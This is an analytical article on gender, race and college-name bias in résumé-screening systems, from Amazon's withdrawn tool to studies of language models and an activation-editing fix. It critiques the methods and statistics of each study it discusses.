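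A model that instead looks for résumés resembling those of existing staff can lower an applicant's score simply because few of those staff attended the applicant's college. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes the tool as closer to this kind and makes the reasonable guess that few Amazon engineers had attended the two colleges.

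Chance may also have contributed to the penalty. In the example, three more hires from the college would have removed it, and the weight of −0.75 is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. The real number of applicants from a college could easily have been smaller than in the example. Wellesley's computer science department had six graduates in 2008 and 55 in 2018, according to The Spoke, and Amazon split its data among 500 models. Developers often shrink the weights on rare terms towards zero because small samples make them unreliable, but nobody outside Amazon knows whether its team did. A weight based on a few applicants could explain why the sources mentioned two women's colleges and not all of them.

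Kevin Parker, then chief executive of the video-interview company HireVue, told Reuters for the same article that automation helped employers look beyond "just Ivy League schools". It can do that if the software measures something new about applicants. But at a firm that has favoured Ivy League graduates, a scorer trained like Amazon's gives an Ivy League name a positive weight.

### Why neutralising a word is not enough

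Amazon tried to fix the scorer by neutralising the terms it had found. Suppose that 40 of the 60 women's college graduates in the example also have "women's" on their résumés. This is plausible because, according to The Spoke, Wellesley students take courses with titles like "Introduction to Women's and Gender Studies". A model trained on both terms splits the penalty between them, about −0.74 for "women's" and −0.33 for the college.

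If a developer then sets the weight on "women's" to zero and changes nothing else, the college keeps its weight of −0.33. If the developer instead deletes the word from every résumé and retrains the model, the college's weight falls to −0.75, because the past decisions still contain the gap between men and women and the college name is the only one of the two terms left to reflect it. Neutralising the college name as well would leave tens of thousands of other terms, many slightly more common on the résumés of one sex.

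Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much real résumés reveal about an applicant's sex. They started with 709,000 résumés from eight US IT firms and matched men with women who had similar skills, experience and degrees. They then removed names, hobbies and a list of gendered words that included "womens", and trained a language model to guess the applicant's sex from what remained. Given the résumés of a randomly chosen woman and man, the model could still pick out the woman's 82% of the time, against 50% by chance. "Wellesley" was the sixth strongest sign of a female applicant.

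When Parasurama and Sedoc removed the 100 most revealing features, the figure fell only to 81%. Removing 10,000 lowered it to 72%, and they could get it to about 70% without making a separate screening model less accurate. Removing 40,000 lowered it to 54% but left the screening model useless. They did not retrain the model that guessed sex after each removal, so a retrained one might have found more signs of sex in the remaining features.

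Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, did retrain their models, using 8,992 letters for applicants to a medical residency. Removing the strongest remaining cues reduced accuracy by no more than 5.5%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models had identified the applicant's gender correctly at most 68% of the time before the removal, and guessing "male" for every letter would have been right about 69% of the time.

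Removing all school names would end the direct penalty on a women's college, but its graduates' résumés would still include course titles and club names often associated with the college. These cues can reveal an applicant's sex without making the screener biased, because the model gives them weight only if they help predict the decisions in its training data. A fix therefore has to address those decisions or the model's results, as well as the words the model uses.

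### What is known about the tool

The evidence that the Amazon tool penalised women's colleges is thin. Dastin's sources were anonymous and did not name the two colleges. Amazon has not published the models, the training data or any test results, so nobody can tell whether graduates of those colleges lost a tenth of a star or two stars, or how many of them the tool scored. The story fits a well-understood mechanism, which is a good reason to believe it in outline, but it can't support an estimate of how large such penalties usually are.

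Some retellings exaggerate the story or change its details. A table in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes the tool as having "filtered out" people who had attended women-only colleges, but Dastin reported only that it downgraded them. Iso and colleagues give the penalised word as "women" instead of "women's". The difference matters because a model that treats each term separately can give the two words quite different weights.

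Much better evidence now exists for other hiring software. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million real applications to 1,700 job postings, all scored by one vendor's tool. The researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled all the recommendations. But when they examined each position separately, 26% of Black applicants had applied to at least one position where the tool's recommendations failed the four-fifths rule for their group. Amazon's 500 models would also have needed separate checks, because an average over every job could hide a penalty in the software developer models.

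Amazon kept working on automated screening. One of Dastin's sources said that the company kept a "much-watered down version" of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and another said that a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity. According to a 2021 internal Amazon paper, obtained by Recode and quoted in Evil HR Lady's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign?* (2022), a newer model "is not evidencing adverse impact". That model reportedly identifies applicants whose résumés resemble those of high-performing employees. If few of those employees went to women's colleges, the model could again put graduates of those colleges at a disadvantage.

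Amazon has since said that for some roles it uses machine learning to advance candidates before a recruiter reads their résumés, and that it monitors the outcomes by gender and race. It gives no figures. Even if women do well overall, the system could still penalize the few who attended women's colleges.

### Why a prompted language model is a different case

People often cite the Amazon tool as a warning about language models, but its preferences came from a different source. Amazon's models learned from one company's records, so their weights reflected who had applied there and how those applications had turned out. An employer who asks a general language model to score a résumé usually gives it no hiring records. Any effect of "Smith College" on the score then comes from the text the developer trained the model on and from later training meant to make its answers helpful and fair. The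 model has no single weight for the college that the employer could inspect or set to zero.

The direction of the bias can differ too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen language models and found only one, GPT-3.5-turbo, that significantly favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Two showed no gap, and others favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The differences Iso and colleagues found between women's college and Ivy League graduates were mostly small and went in both directions.

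Training on hiring records doesn't always produce a penalty against women. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared general language models with a ranker that Eightfold, a recruiting-software company, had trained on hiring data. On about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, Eightfold's ranker put 64.2% of women and 59.9% of men above its cut-off. GPT-4o, which had no training on hiring data and scored the same résumés with names removed, put 68.4% of women and 68.2% of men above its own. All the researchers worked for Eightfold, and they reported no results by college. Their result still fits the idea that a penalty depends on the decisions in the training data and on what the developers do about them.

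An employer can also combine the two approaches by training a general language model further on its own past decisions. That would bring back the Amazon problem in a model whose weights are much harder to inspect.

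## Twelve language models compare Ivy League, HBCU and women's college graduates

The most direct test of how language models treat these three kinds of college is a study that Iso and colleagues at Megagon Labs presented at a major language-technology conference in April 2025. They concluded that recent models have largely stopped reacting to a candidate's sex and race but still react to the college. In the most accurate models, the average differences between college types were tiny, and some of the weaker models gave HBCU graduates higher scores than Ivy League graduates. Other papers now cite the study as evidence that models favour prestigious universities, but its tables don't show that.

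### How the researchers produced 384,000 scores

The 400 pairs of job descriptions and résumés came from Machamp, a proprietary collection whose pairs are labeled as matches or not. Iso and colleagues randomly drew five matched and five unmatched pairs from each of the 40 occupational groups. They then made 80 versions of each pair by changing the candidate's name and college, and had twelve models score all 32,000 versions from 1 to 10. This produced 384,000 scores, so each model apparently scored each version only once.

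The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, four generations of Meta's Llama, three versions of Mistral 7B (a much smaller model from a French company), and two versions of Yi from the Chinese company 01.AI. The sixteen replacement colleges were the Ivy League universities, HBCUs, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges listed in the opening section.

Because the pairs had labels, the researchers could measure how well each model did the task. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen matched pair above a randomly chosen unmatched one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Llama 1, Llama 2, Mistral v0.1 and the first Yi model did little better than guessing. GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral v0.2 reached about 0.8. Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Yi-1.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o reached about 0.9.

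### When a difference counts as bias

To find out which details moved the scores, the researchers used linear regression with an L1 penalty, a method better known as the lasso. Ordinary linear regression predicts each score by adding up a coefficient for every attribute of the résumé, and it picks the coefficients that minimise the squared error. The lasso also charges for every coefficient that isn't zero:

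$$\hat{b} = \arg\min_{b}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Bigl(y_i - b_0 - \sum_k b_k x_{ik}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |b_k|$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of version *i*, and $x_{ik}$ is 1 if that version has attribute *k*, such as an HBCU degree, and 0 if it doesn't. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Men, white candidates and Ivy League graduates are the reference groups, so the HBCU coefficient estimates how much higher or lower HBCU graduates score than Ivy League graduates.

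The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. Suppose an occupation has 200 scores for Ivy League graduates and 200 for HBCU graduates, and nothing else varies. The lasso then shrinks the difference between the two averages by λ/100, or to zero if the difference is smaller than that.

| Difference between the two averages (invented) | Coefficient if λ = 1 | Coefficient if λ = 5 |
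|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Iso and colleagues applied the method to each occupation separately and treated an attribute as influencing a model if its coefficient stayed nonzero. This happens only when the attribute improves the predictions by more than the penalty, so the same difference of 0.04 points counts as bias under one penalty and not under another. They don't report which penalty they used or how they chose it.

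### Which graduates scored higher

By this count, Llama 1 reacted to the candidate's sex in about 60% of occupations and to race in about 80%. Later Llama models and the GPT series showed little or no reaction to either. Reactions to the college were more common, though they too became rarer over time in most model families. The exception was Llama 3.1, which reacted to the college in 40% of occupations, up from 20% for Llama 3.

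That is a rise from 8 occupations to 16. Whether chance could explain it depends on how many occupations the two sets share, which the researchers don't report. If all eight of Llama 3's occupations are among the sixteen, a change this lopsided would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If none are, it would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

The percentages also don't show which graduates benefited, or by how much. For that, the researchers give average coefficients for occupations grouped by their share of white workers in the HBCU comparison and of women in the women's college comparison. In the table below, a positive number means the HBCU or women's college graduates scored higher than Ivy League graduates, and a plain 0 means the average was zero to four decimal places.

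| Model | AUC (approx.) | HBCU: white workers over-represented | HBCU: proportionate | HBCU: white workers under-represented | Women's college: mostly male jobs | Women's college: balanced jobs | Women's college: mostly female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.5 | +0.206 | +0.463 | +0.094 | +0.060 | +0.222 | +0.174 |
| Llama 2 | 0.5 | +0.070 | +0.138 | −0.029 | −0.046 | +0.027 | −0.059 |
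| Llama 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | +0.016 | 0 | −0.017 | −0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.9 | +0.022 | 0 | +0.031 | −0.003 | −0.034 | −0.006 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 0.5 | +0.199 | +0.294 | −0.088 | +0.014 | −0.022 | −0.113 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 0.8 | +0.043 | −0.010 | −0.004 | −0.191 | +0.177 | −0.070 |
| Mistral v0.3 | below 0.8 | +0.187 | +0.125 | −0.004 | +0.029 | +0.089 | −0.102 |
| Yi | 0.5 | +0.058 | −0.279 | −0.019 | +0.139 | −0.009 | −0.054 |
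| Yi-1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.005 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.006 | −0.011 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.008 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.010 |

HBCU graduates scored higher than Ivy League graduates in 14 of the 36 averages and lower in 10. The largest of all the coefficients, Llama 1's +0.463, favours HBCU graduates by almost half a point. A preference for prestige would have lowered their scores relative to Ivy League graduates, so something else must have raised them. The cause probably wasn't simply that the model inferred the candidate's race from the college, because in the same occupations Llama 1's coefficient for a Black candidate's name was only +0.001. An employer would have had no reason to use Llama 1, though, since it could barely tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. The three largest HBCU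 coefficients in either direction, which include Yi's −0.279, all came from models with an AUC of about 0.5.

Women's college graduates scored lower than Ivy League graduates in 19 averages and higher in 10. GPT-3.5-turbo scored them lower in all three groups of occupations, but by less than 0.02 points each time. Mistral v0.2's coefficients were much larger and varied in sign: −0.191 in mostly male jobs, +0.177 in balanced ones and −0.070 in mostly female ones.

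If Mistral v0.2 had treated women's colleges only as a sign that the candidate was a woman, women's names should have moved its scores in the same direction. Instead, the names raised scores slightly in mostly male jobs (+0.025) and lowered them in balanced jobs (−0.047), the opposite of the colleges' effect in both cases. Harvard and Smith also differ in prestige, not only in whom they admit, which complicates the comparison.

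An employer who interviews everyone above some cut-off will want to know what these numbers mean for interviews. For whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the difference between two groups' average scores equals the sum of their interview-rate gaps at the nine possible cut-offs:

$$E[s \mid A] - E[s \mid B] = \sum_{c=2}^{10} \bigl[P(s \ge c \mid A) - P(s \ge c \mid B)\bigr]$$

Taken at face value, Llama 1's +0.463 therefore corresponds to an average gap of about 5 percentage points in favour of HBCU graduates, which is large enough to matter. Among the five most accurate models, the largest coefficient in the table is Llama 3.1's −0.034 for women's colleges in balanced jobs, which corresponds to an average gap of 0.4 points. The gap at a particular cut-off could be larger, but no more than 3.4 points if all the changes went the same way. The lasso also shrank these coefficients, so the real differences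 were probably somewhat bigger.

### Does education bias persist?

The prompt listed education, but not the name, among the factors to consider. A model that reacts to the college may therefore just be following instructions, while one that changes its score when Kenneth becomes Krystal has used something irrelevant. The claim that bias over education has outlasted bias over sex and race overlooks this difference and treats all three as the same kind of fault. The researchers could have tested this explanation by telling the models to judge the degree and ignore the institution, but they left changes to the prompt for future work because they wanted to measure the models' default behaviour.

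A bigger problem is that the researchers call the bias "statistically significant" in their chart of these percentages but describe no significance test, and selection by the lasso isn't one. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, simulated data with 1,000 unrelated variables, of which 200 had strong real effects. As they relaxed the penalty, the lasso selected its first irrelevant variable after finding only about 32 of the real ones on average. By the time it had found all 200, about 15% of its selections were false. The regressions on college and name have only a handful of variables, so those rates don't carry over, but the lasso can still keep a coefficient by chance. Because selection alone doesn't establish significance, Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues (2014) developed separate tests for variables the lasso has selected, in *Exact Post-Selection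 Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures*.

Iso and colleagues cite *Bias Identification and Attribution in NLP Models With Regression and Effect Sizes* (Dayanik, Vu and Padó, 2022) for their method, but Dayanik and colleagues advise against using it this way. They recommend testing for bias with a full set of variables, "without feature selection", and reporting both the significance of each coefficient and how much of the variation in the scores it explains. Iso and colleagues report neither, although both matter because even a trivial difference is statistically significant in a large enough dataset.

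A zero from the lasso also means only that any effect was too small to survive the penalty, not that there was none. Education had more chances than sex to show an effect, because it has three coefficients (HBCU, women's college and lesser-known college) and sex has one. If each coefficient survived 10% of the time by chance alone, a model with no real preferences would appear biased on sex in 10% of occupations and on education in 27%. Race also has three coefficients, so the number of coefficients can't explain why models reacted more often to colleges than to race.

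Each model produced 800 scores per occupation, but these came from only ten résumés. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's answers to versions of one résumé are correlated, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, compared versions of the same résumé, and counted each candidate once. By that standard, a result for one occupation in the college study has a sample size of ten.

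Scoring each version once adds to the uncertainty. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) gave the same résumés to the same models seven times. GPT-6 Luna's score for an unchanged résumé typically varied by about 4 points out of 100, and about 30% of the candidates on its usual top-five shortlists dropped out in a given run. GPT-6.1 Sol was steadier, but about 18% of the candidates on its usual shortlists still dropped out.

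Four points out of 100 is about 0.37 on a scale from 1 to 10. If the older models were as noisy as GPT-6 Luna, the difference between two college types in one occupation, with 200 scores for each, would have a standard error of about 0.04. That is larger than any coefficient in the table for the five most accurate models. Those coefficients average several occupations, which reduces the noise, but the 20% and 40% figures for Llama come from single occupations. The older models may have been less noisy, but Iso and colleagues don't report how much randomness their settings allowed and ran no repeats to measure it.

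The researchers also apply their own standard unevenly. In occupations where white workers are over-represented, GPT-3.5-turbo's coefficient for Black candidates is −0.0097, yet they write that the GPT series shows "no clear sign" of racial bias. The same model's coefficients for women's colleges run from −0.0093 to −0.0182, which they describe as a bias that remains unaddressed "even in OpenAI's models". For GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, the two later OpenAI models in the study, every women's college coefficient is zero except one, which is slightly positive.

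A small average can hide a large effect in one occupation. If Llama 3.1's −0.034 covers ten balanced occupations, it could be the average of nine zeros and one penalty of about a third of a point. Opposite effects can also cancel. The simple average of Mistral v0.2's three women's college coefficients is only −0.03, although two of them are close to a fifth of a point. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the same problem in the 4 million real applications described earlier.

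The exact zeros are more reassuring on this point, because opposite effects would rarely cancel to four decimal places. GPT-4o's college coefficients almost certainly fell to zero in nearly every occupation.

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 probably did react more to colleges than to names, which supports part of the headline. For both models, every average coefficient for sex and race is exactly zero, while several of the college coefficients are not. But the reaction to colleges was small on average, and Llama 3.1 tended to favour HBCU graduates over Ivy League graduates and slightly favoured Ivy League graduates over those from women's colleges.

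None of these results measure the effect of prestige. The natural comparison is between the Ivy League and the lesser-known universities, since both groups admit men and women and neither includes an HBCU. The researchers had models score résumés from the lesser-known universities but left the coefficients out of the table. Some of Llama 3.1's sixteen occupations may be counted only because of those universities, but readers can't tell from the published results. Even so, *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests prestige separately from country, cites the study as showing that prestige bias in hiring persists after developers train models to reduce demographic bias. Ul Haq and colleagues also cite it for discrimination by "university prestige".

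### Names and colleges on the same résumé

Fairness depends partly on how signals combine, such as whether a Howard degree affects a Black candidate's score differently from a white candidate's. The study's design makes this hard to answer. It uses 80 names, five for each sex in each of eight locales, with two locales for each racial group. Each résumé has only 80 versions, so the names alone account for all of them. Combining every name with each of the four types of college would have taken 320 versions, and with each of the sixteen colleges 1,280. The researchers' outline of the design lists two sexes, eight locales and four types of college, which multiply to 64 rather than 80.

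Each named version probably received one college, but the researchers don't explain how they paired names with colleges. If they did it at random, the regression could still separate the effect of the name from that of the college. If they used a fixed rule that tied certain names to certain colleges, some of the apparent college effect could come from the names.

Even random pairing of names and colleges would produce unrealistic candidates. Most real HBCU students are Black, but only a quarter of the names represent Black candidates, so about three-quarters of the HBCU graduates would have had white, Asian or Hispanic names. Half of the women's college graduates would have had names from the lists for men. If a model scored those unlikely résumés lower, the women's college coefficient would fall even if the model did not penalize real graduates.

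To compare the effect of a college across races, the regression would need an interaction term:

$$y = b_0 + b_R R + b_C C + b_{RC}\,R\,C$$

In this simplified version, *R* is 1 for a Black candidate and 0 for a white one, and *C* is 1 for an HBCU and 0 for an Ivy League university. The coefficient $b_{RC}$ measures how much the effect of an HBCU differs between Black and white candidates. Without it, a model that raised scores for white HBCU graduates and lowered them by the same amount for Black HBCU graduates could appear neutral. The researchers don't report this coefficient. They probably had enough data to estimate it, since each model would have about 2,000 scores for each combination of race and college type if the two were paired evenly.

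At least 13 of the 80 names are listed under the wrong sex. The researchers took the names from a program that generates fictional ones and evidently didn't check them all. The list of Ghanaian men includes Joanna, Constance and Karen, and the list of Ghanaian women includes Aaron and Benjamin. Lucía, Juana and Blanca are listed as Mexican men, and Eugenio, Rodrigo and Renato as Mexican women. With this many errors, a model's real preference for one sex would appear at no more than about two-thirds of its true size, and the penalty would then shrink it further. This weakens both the finding that newer models ignore sex and the contrast with education.

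All the Black candidates have Zulu or Ghanaian names, such as Bhekisisa Nonduma and Kwaku Tawia-Anokye. A model may well take these for immigrants' names, so a zero coefficient for them is weak evidence about Black Americans with names like Jalen or Nia. Gaddis used names of that kind, which are closer to those on most HBCU graduates' résumés.

Spelman raises a similar problem because it is both an HBCU and a women's college, but the researchers count it only as an HBCU. Their four women's colleges are all predominantly white institutions. If a model favoured HBCUs and marked down women's colleges, the two effects would pull a Spelman graduate's score in opposite directions. The study reports a single coefficient for all four HBCUs, so it can't isolate the net effect on Spelman graduates. A later test comparing Howard and Morehouse with Georgetown and Emory separates race from prestige better.

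### Whether newer models behave the same way

The newest of the twelve models, Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024, and employers can now choose far more capable ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison of colleges on models released in 2026.

In newer tests, Ul Haq and colleagues changed a candidate's name, or stated the candidate's sex, ethnicity or origin outright, but didn't change the colleges. Neither GPT-6 Luna nor GPT-6.1 Sol showed a statistically significant change in average score or rank, and the largest average difference in score was 0.33 points out of 100. That agrees with the finding that recent models hardly react to these traits, although the researchers warn that random variation could be hiding a bias.

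Their scoring method would be useful for this. The model rates each résumé on seven criteria, including education, and a fixed formula combines the ratings. Changing the college should then affect only the education rating. If it also changed the ratings for skills or experience, the model would be using the college to judge things the rest of the résumé already describes.

Keita and colleagues come closer to varying education but can't isolate its effect, because they change it together with the candidate's name and other details. Their résumés for white candidates mention a university alumni network and education at "majority-population institutions", while those for other groups list different affiliations and sometimes a language. Four of their five models come from families that the college study had already covered (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral).

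A current model may not share even the direction of an older model's preferences. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which compared models released over three years, found that the direction of hiring bias reversed between generations. The college study found a smaller change, with Llama 3.1 reacting to colleges in twice as many occupations as the version just before it. Iso and colleagues sensibly advise employers to audit their screeners regularly and not to rely on a test from before an update. Their own results may also not hold for newer models.

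## Howard and Morehouse against Georgetown and Emory

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared two HBCUs with two predominantly white institutions in the same cities, which separates race from prestige better than comparing Harvard with Howard. Four language models recommended the HBCU candidates for interview more often, by 2.3 to 7.6 percentage points on average, although every prompt contained a warning against bias. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender removed most of the gap, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the models treated the college's name as a sign of race.

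### One added line

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real information technology résumés from an existing collection, removed names and email addresses, and added a line describing the candidate as an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was Howard or Georgetown, both in Washington, D.C., or Morehouse or Emory, both in Atlanta.

The models had to say whether the candidate should get an interview. The prompt said that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT jobs on the West Coast, and it quoted at length from the company's careers page about its culture. It also included one of four anti-bias instructions. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another forbade discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth and longest warned against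 assumptions based on "names, affiliations, or identity signals".

The company description seems to matter a great deal. In a parallel test, Karvonen and Marks signalled race with names instead of colleges. Without company details, the same four models showed average racial gaps of under 2 points. With Meta's description in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, the most affected model, rose from about 2 points to more than 11, in favour of Black candidates. The researchers report the college test only with Meta's description, so the college line might have had little effect without it.

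The researchers tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with names but not with colleges. Given Meta's description, all three favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, which suggests that those passages didn't cause it.

### The size of the preference

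The table shows the share of candidates whom each open model (one whose weights anyone can download) recommended for interview, averaged over the four instructions. The last column gives the gap between Black and white names in the parallel test with the same company description. The gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Georgetown or Emory | Howard or Morehouse | College gap | Range across instructions | Name gap |
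|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 80.6% | 82.9% | 2.3 | 1.3 to 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 82.8% | 85.4% | 2.6 | 1.4 to 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 50.4% | 57.9% | 7.6 | 5.4 to 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 54.1% | 61.7% | 7.6 | 4.5 to 13.1 | 11.6 |

All sixteen combinations of model and instruction favoured the HBCU candidates, but some of the differences are tiny because each combination produced only about 220 answers for each type of college. Gemma-2's smallest gap is three extra interviews for HBCU candidates. Mistral's largest is 29, with 148 recommendations for HBCU candidates and 119 for the others, out of 222 each. The others' rate is 0.804 times the HBCU rate, so even this gap just passes the four-fifths rule.

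The averages are also less certain than they look. Karvonen and Marks calculated their error bars as if the four instructions were independent experiments, but they used the same résumés under all four.

The long instruction that specifically mentions affiliations went with the largest gap, 6.1 points averaged over the four models. The short legal reminder went with the smallest, 3.6. The difference between them could be chance, but telling the models to ignore affiliations clearly wasn't enough. (The researchers report no college test without any instruction, so the warnings may have reduced the gap somewhat.)

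They also report no version without a college line, so the HBCU might have helped candidates, the white institution might have hurt them, or both might have helped by different amounts. Mistral recommended 58% of candidates in the college test and 40% in the name test, although the résumés and the company description were the same. Perhaps it treated membership of any alumni tech network as a professional strength. The other three models' overall rates hardly differed between the two tests.

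These gaps are much larger than the differences Iso and colleagues found in their most accurate models, but the tasks were different. They averaged scores for specific jobs. Here, a model had to answer yes or no with very little job information, and a small effect can change a borderline answer.

Commenters on the researchers' post about the study, *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild*, criticized the thin job description. The researchers agreed and explained that the résumés covered such a wide range of IT skills that most would have matched any one detailed advertisement poorly. That is a sensible reason for the design, but the gap might be smaller at an employer that lists its requirements.

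### Moving each activation to the midpoint

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to change what the models computed. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers have found that a concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model treat the text as more or less associated with the concept.

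To find the race direction, the researchers used a separate collection of invented decision scenarios from Anthropic, about matters such as hiring and credit. The scenarios state the person's race outright or suggest it with a name. The researchers averaged a layer's activations over the scenarios about white people, giving $r_W$, and over those about Black people, giving $r_B$. They divided the difference by σ, the standard deviation of each number in the activation, so that a few highly variable numbers would not dominate. Then they scaled the result to length 1:

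$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_W - r_B}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{d}}{\lVert \tilde{d} \rVert}$$

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. An activation's position along the direction *u* is the dot product $v \cdot u$. The neutral position *b* is halfway between the two groups' averages, and the edit moves every activation *v* to that position:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_W \cdot u + r_B \cdot u), \qquad v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

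This method is called affine concept editing. Karvonen and Marks also computed a gender direction the same way and subtracted a second term for it. They applied the edit to every token in every layer while the model processed the résumé.

As an invented example, suppose an activation has only two numbers and σ is 1 for both. The average is (0, 0) for scenarios about Black people and (8, 6) for those about white people. The difference between the averages has length 10, so *u* is (0.8, 0.6). The groups' positions along *u* are 0 and 10, and the midpoint is 5.

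| Résumé version (invented) | Activation | Position along *u* | Edited activation | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | (3, −4) | 0 | (7, −1) | 5 |
| Georgetown | (14, −2) | 10 | (10, −5) | 5 |

The two versions now have the same position along the race direction but still differ by (3, −4). That difference is at right angles to the race direction and could reflect anything else the model associates with the two colleges, including their prestige. The edit would remove the model's preference if it depended only on race, but would leave it in place if it depended on prestige and prestige was unrelated to the race direction.

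A simpler method sets the position to zero instead of to the midpoint. In this example, zero is the average for Black people, so the model would represent every candidate as Black. Karvonen and Marks found in early trials that this method worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

### What the edit did

In the next table, a positive gap favours the HBCU candidates and a negative one favours those from Georgetown or Emory. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that researchers use to measure a model's general ability.

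| Model | Georgetown or Emory | Howard or Morehouse | Remaining gap | Change in overall interview rate | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 80.4% | 80.7% | +0.3 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 87.2% | 88.2% | +1.0 | +3.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 69.8% | 67.7% | −2.1 | +14.6 | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 51.7% | 50.7% | −1.0 | −6.7 | −0.1 |

Every average gap fell below 2.5 points, the limit that Karvonen and Marks give for all their tests, but the gap under a single instruction could exceed it. The edited Gemma-3 12B favoured Georgetown and Emory candidates by 4.5 points under the instruction that forbids discrimination in both directions.

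Three of the models lost little general ability. Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU, which an employer might notice, but MMLU tests dozens of academic subjects and is a weak measure of how well a model judges résumés.

The change in the overall interview rate is more worrying, and the researchers say less about it. Closing a gap of 7.6 points can be done without moving the overall rate more than 3.8 points, since the two groups can meet somewhere between their original rates. Gemma-3 12B's overall rate rose by 14.6 points, from 54% to 69%. Karvonen and Marks saw a similar jump in the name test and attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't explain a rise this large. The edit must have changed something else about how the model judged candidates. An employer that adopts it would need to check that the model can still tell strong candidates from weak ones, which the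 researchers did not measure.

The method also requires access to a model's activations. An employer that downloads an open model can use the method, but one that sends résumés to a commercial model through the vendor's website generally cannot.

### Did the models read the college as race?

There is a fairly strong case that the college gap reflects a racial preference. The race direction comes from scenarios that signal race with names or plain statements, not with alumni networks. If the models had preferred Howard for its location or its computing courses, that preference would be unlikely to lie along this direction, yet the edit removed most of the gap in all four models. Before the edit, the two models with the largest name gaps also had the largest college gaps, as expected if both came from the same preference. With only four models, though, that pattern is weak support.

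Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they can't definitively isolate race as the cause. They rely on edits they call "race-specific", but their formula changes race and gender together. Making the race and gender edits separately would show which one closed the gap.

A direction computed from racial groups can also contain more than race. In the text that models learn from, Black and white Americans differ on average in income, where they live and which colleges they attend. The average difference between the groups' activations will probably include some of these other differences. The edit could then remove a response to a college's prestige or its students' family income, and the result would look exactly as if it had removed a racial preference.

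The researchers do not report a control edit that moves activations a similar distance in a random direction. If such an edit also shrank the gap, the success of the race direction would mean much less. General disruption to the model is an unlikely explanation for the smaller gap in Gemma-2, whose overall interview rate barely changed, but it is harder to dismiss for Gemma-3 12B.

Nguyen and Tan (2025) found that race directions can be less general than this result implies. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, they searched two small models for the part of their activations that represented race in simplified admissions and hiring tasks. Editing that part cut the models' bias by roughly half, but the edit worked poorly when the prompt's format changed. They concluded that a model may represent race differently after even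 a slight change to the task. Karvonen and Marks knew of this problem and deliberately took their directions from data unlike the résumés. Their edit still worked on the résumés, perhaps because they used a different method or larger models.

A researcher could easily check this more directly by measuring where the Howard and Georgetown versions of a résumé fall along the race direction before any edit. If Howard falls near the average for Black names and a college's prestige doesn't affect its position, the models probably treat the college as a signal of race. Karvonen and Marks don't report these positions.

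### Four colleges that differ in more than race

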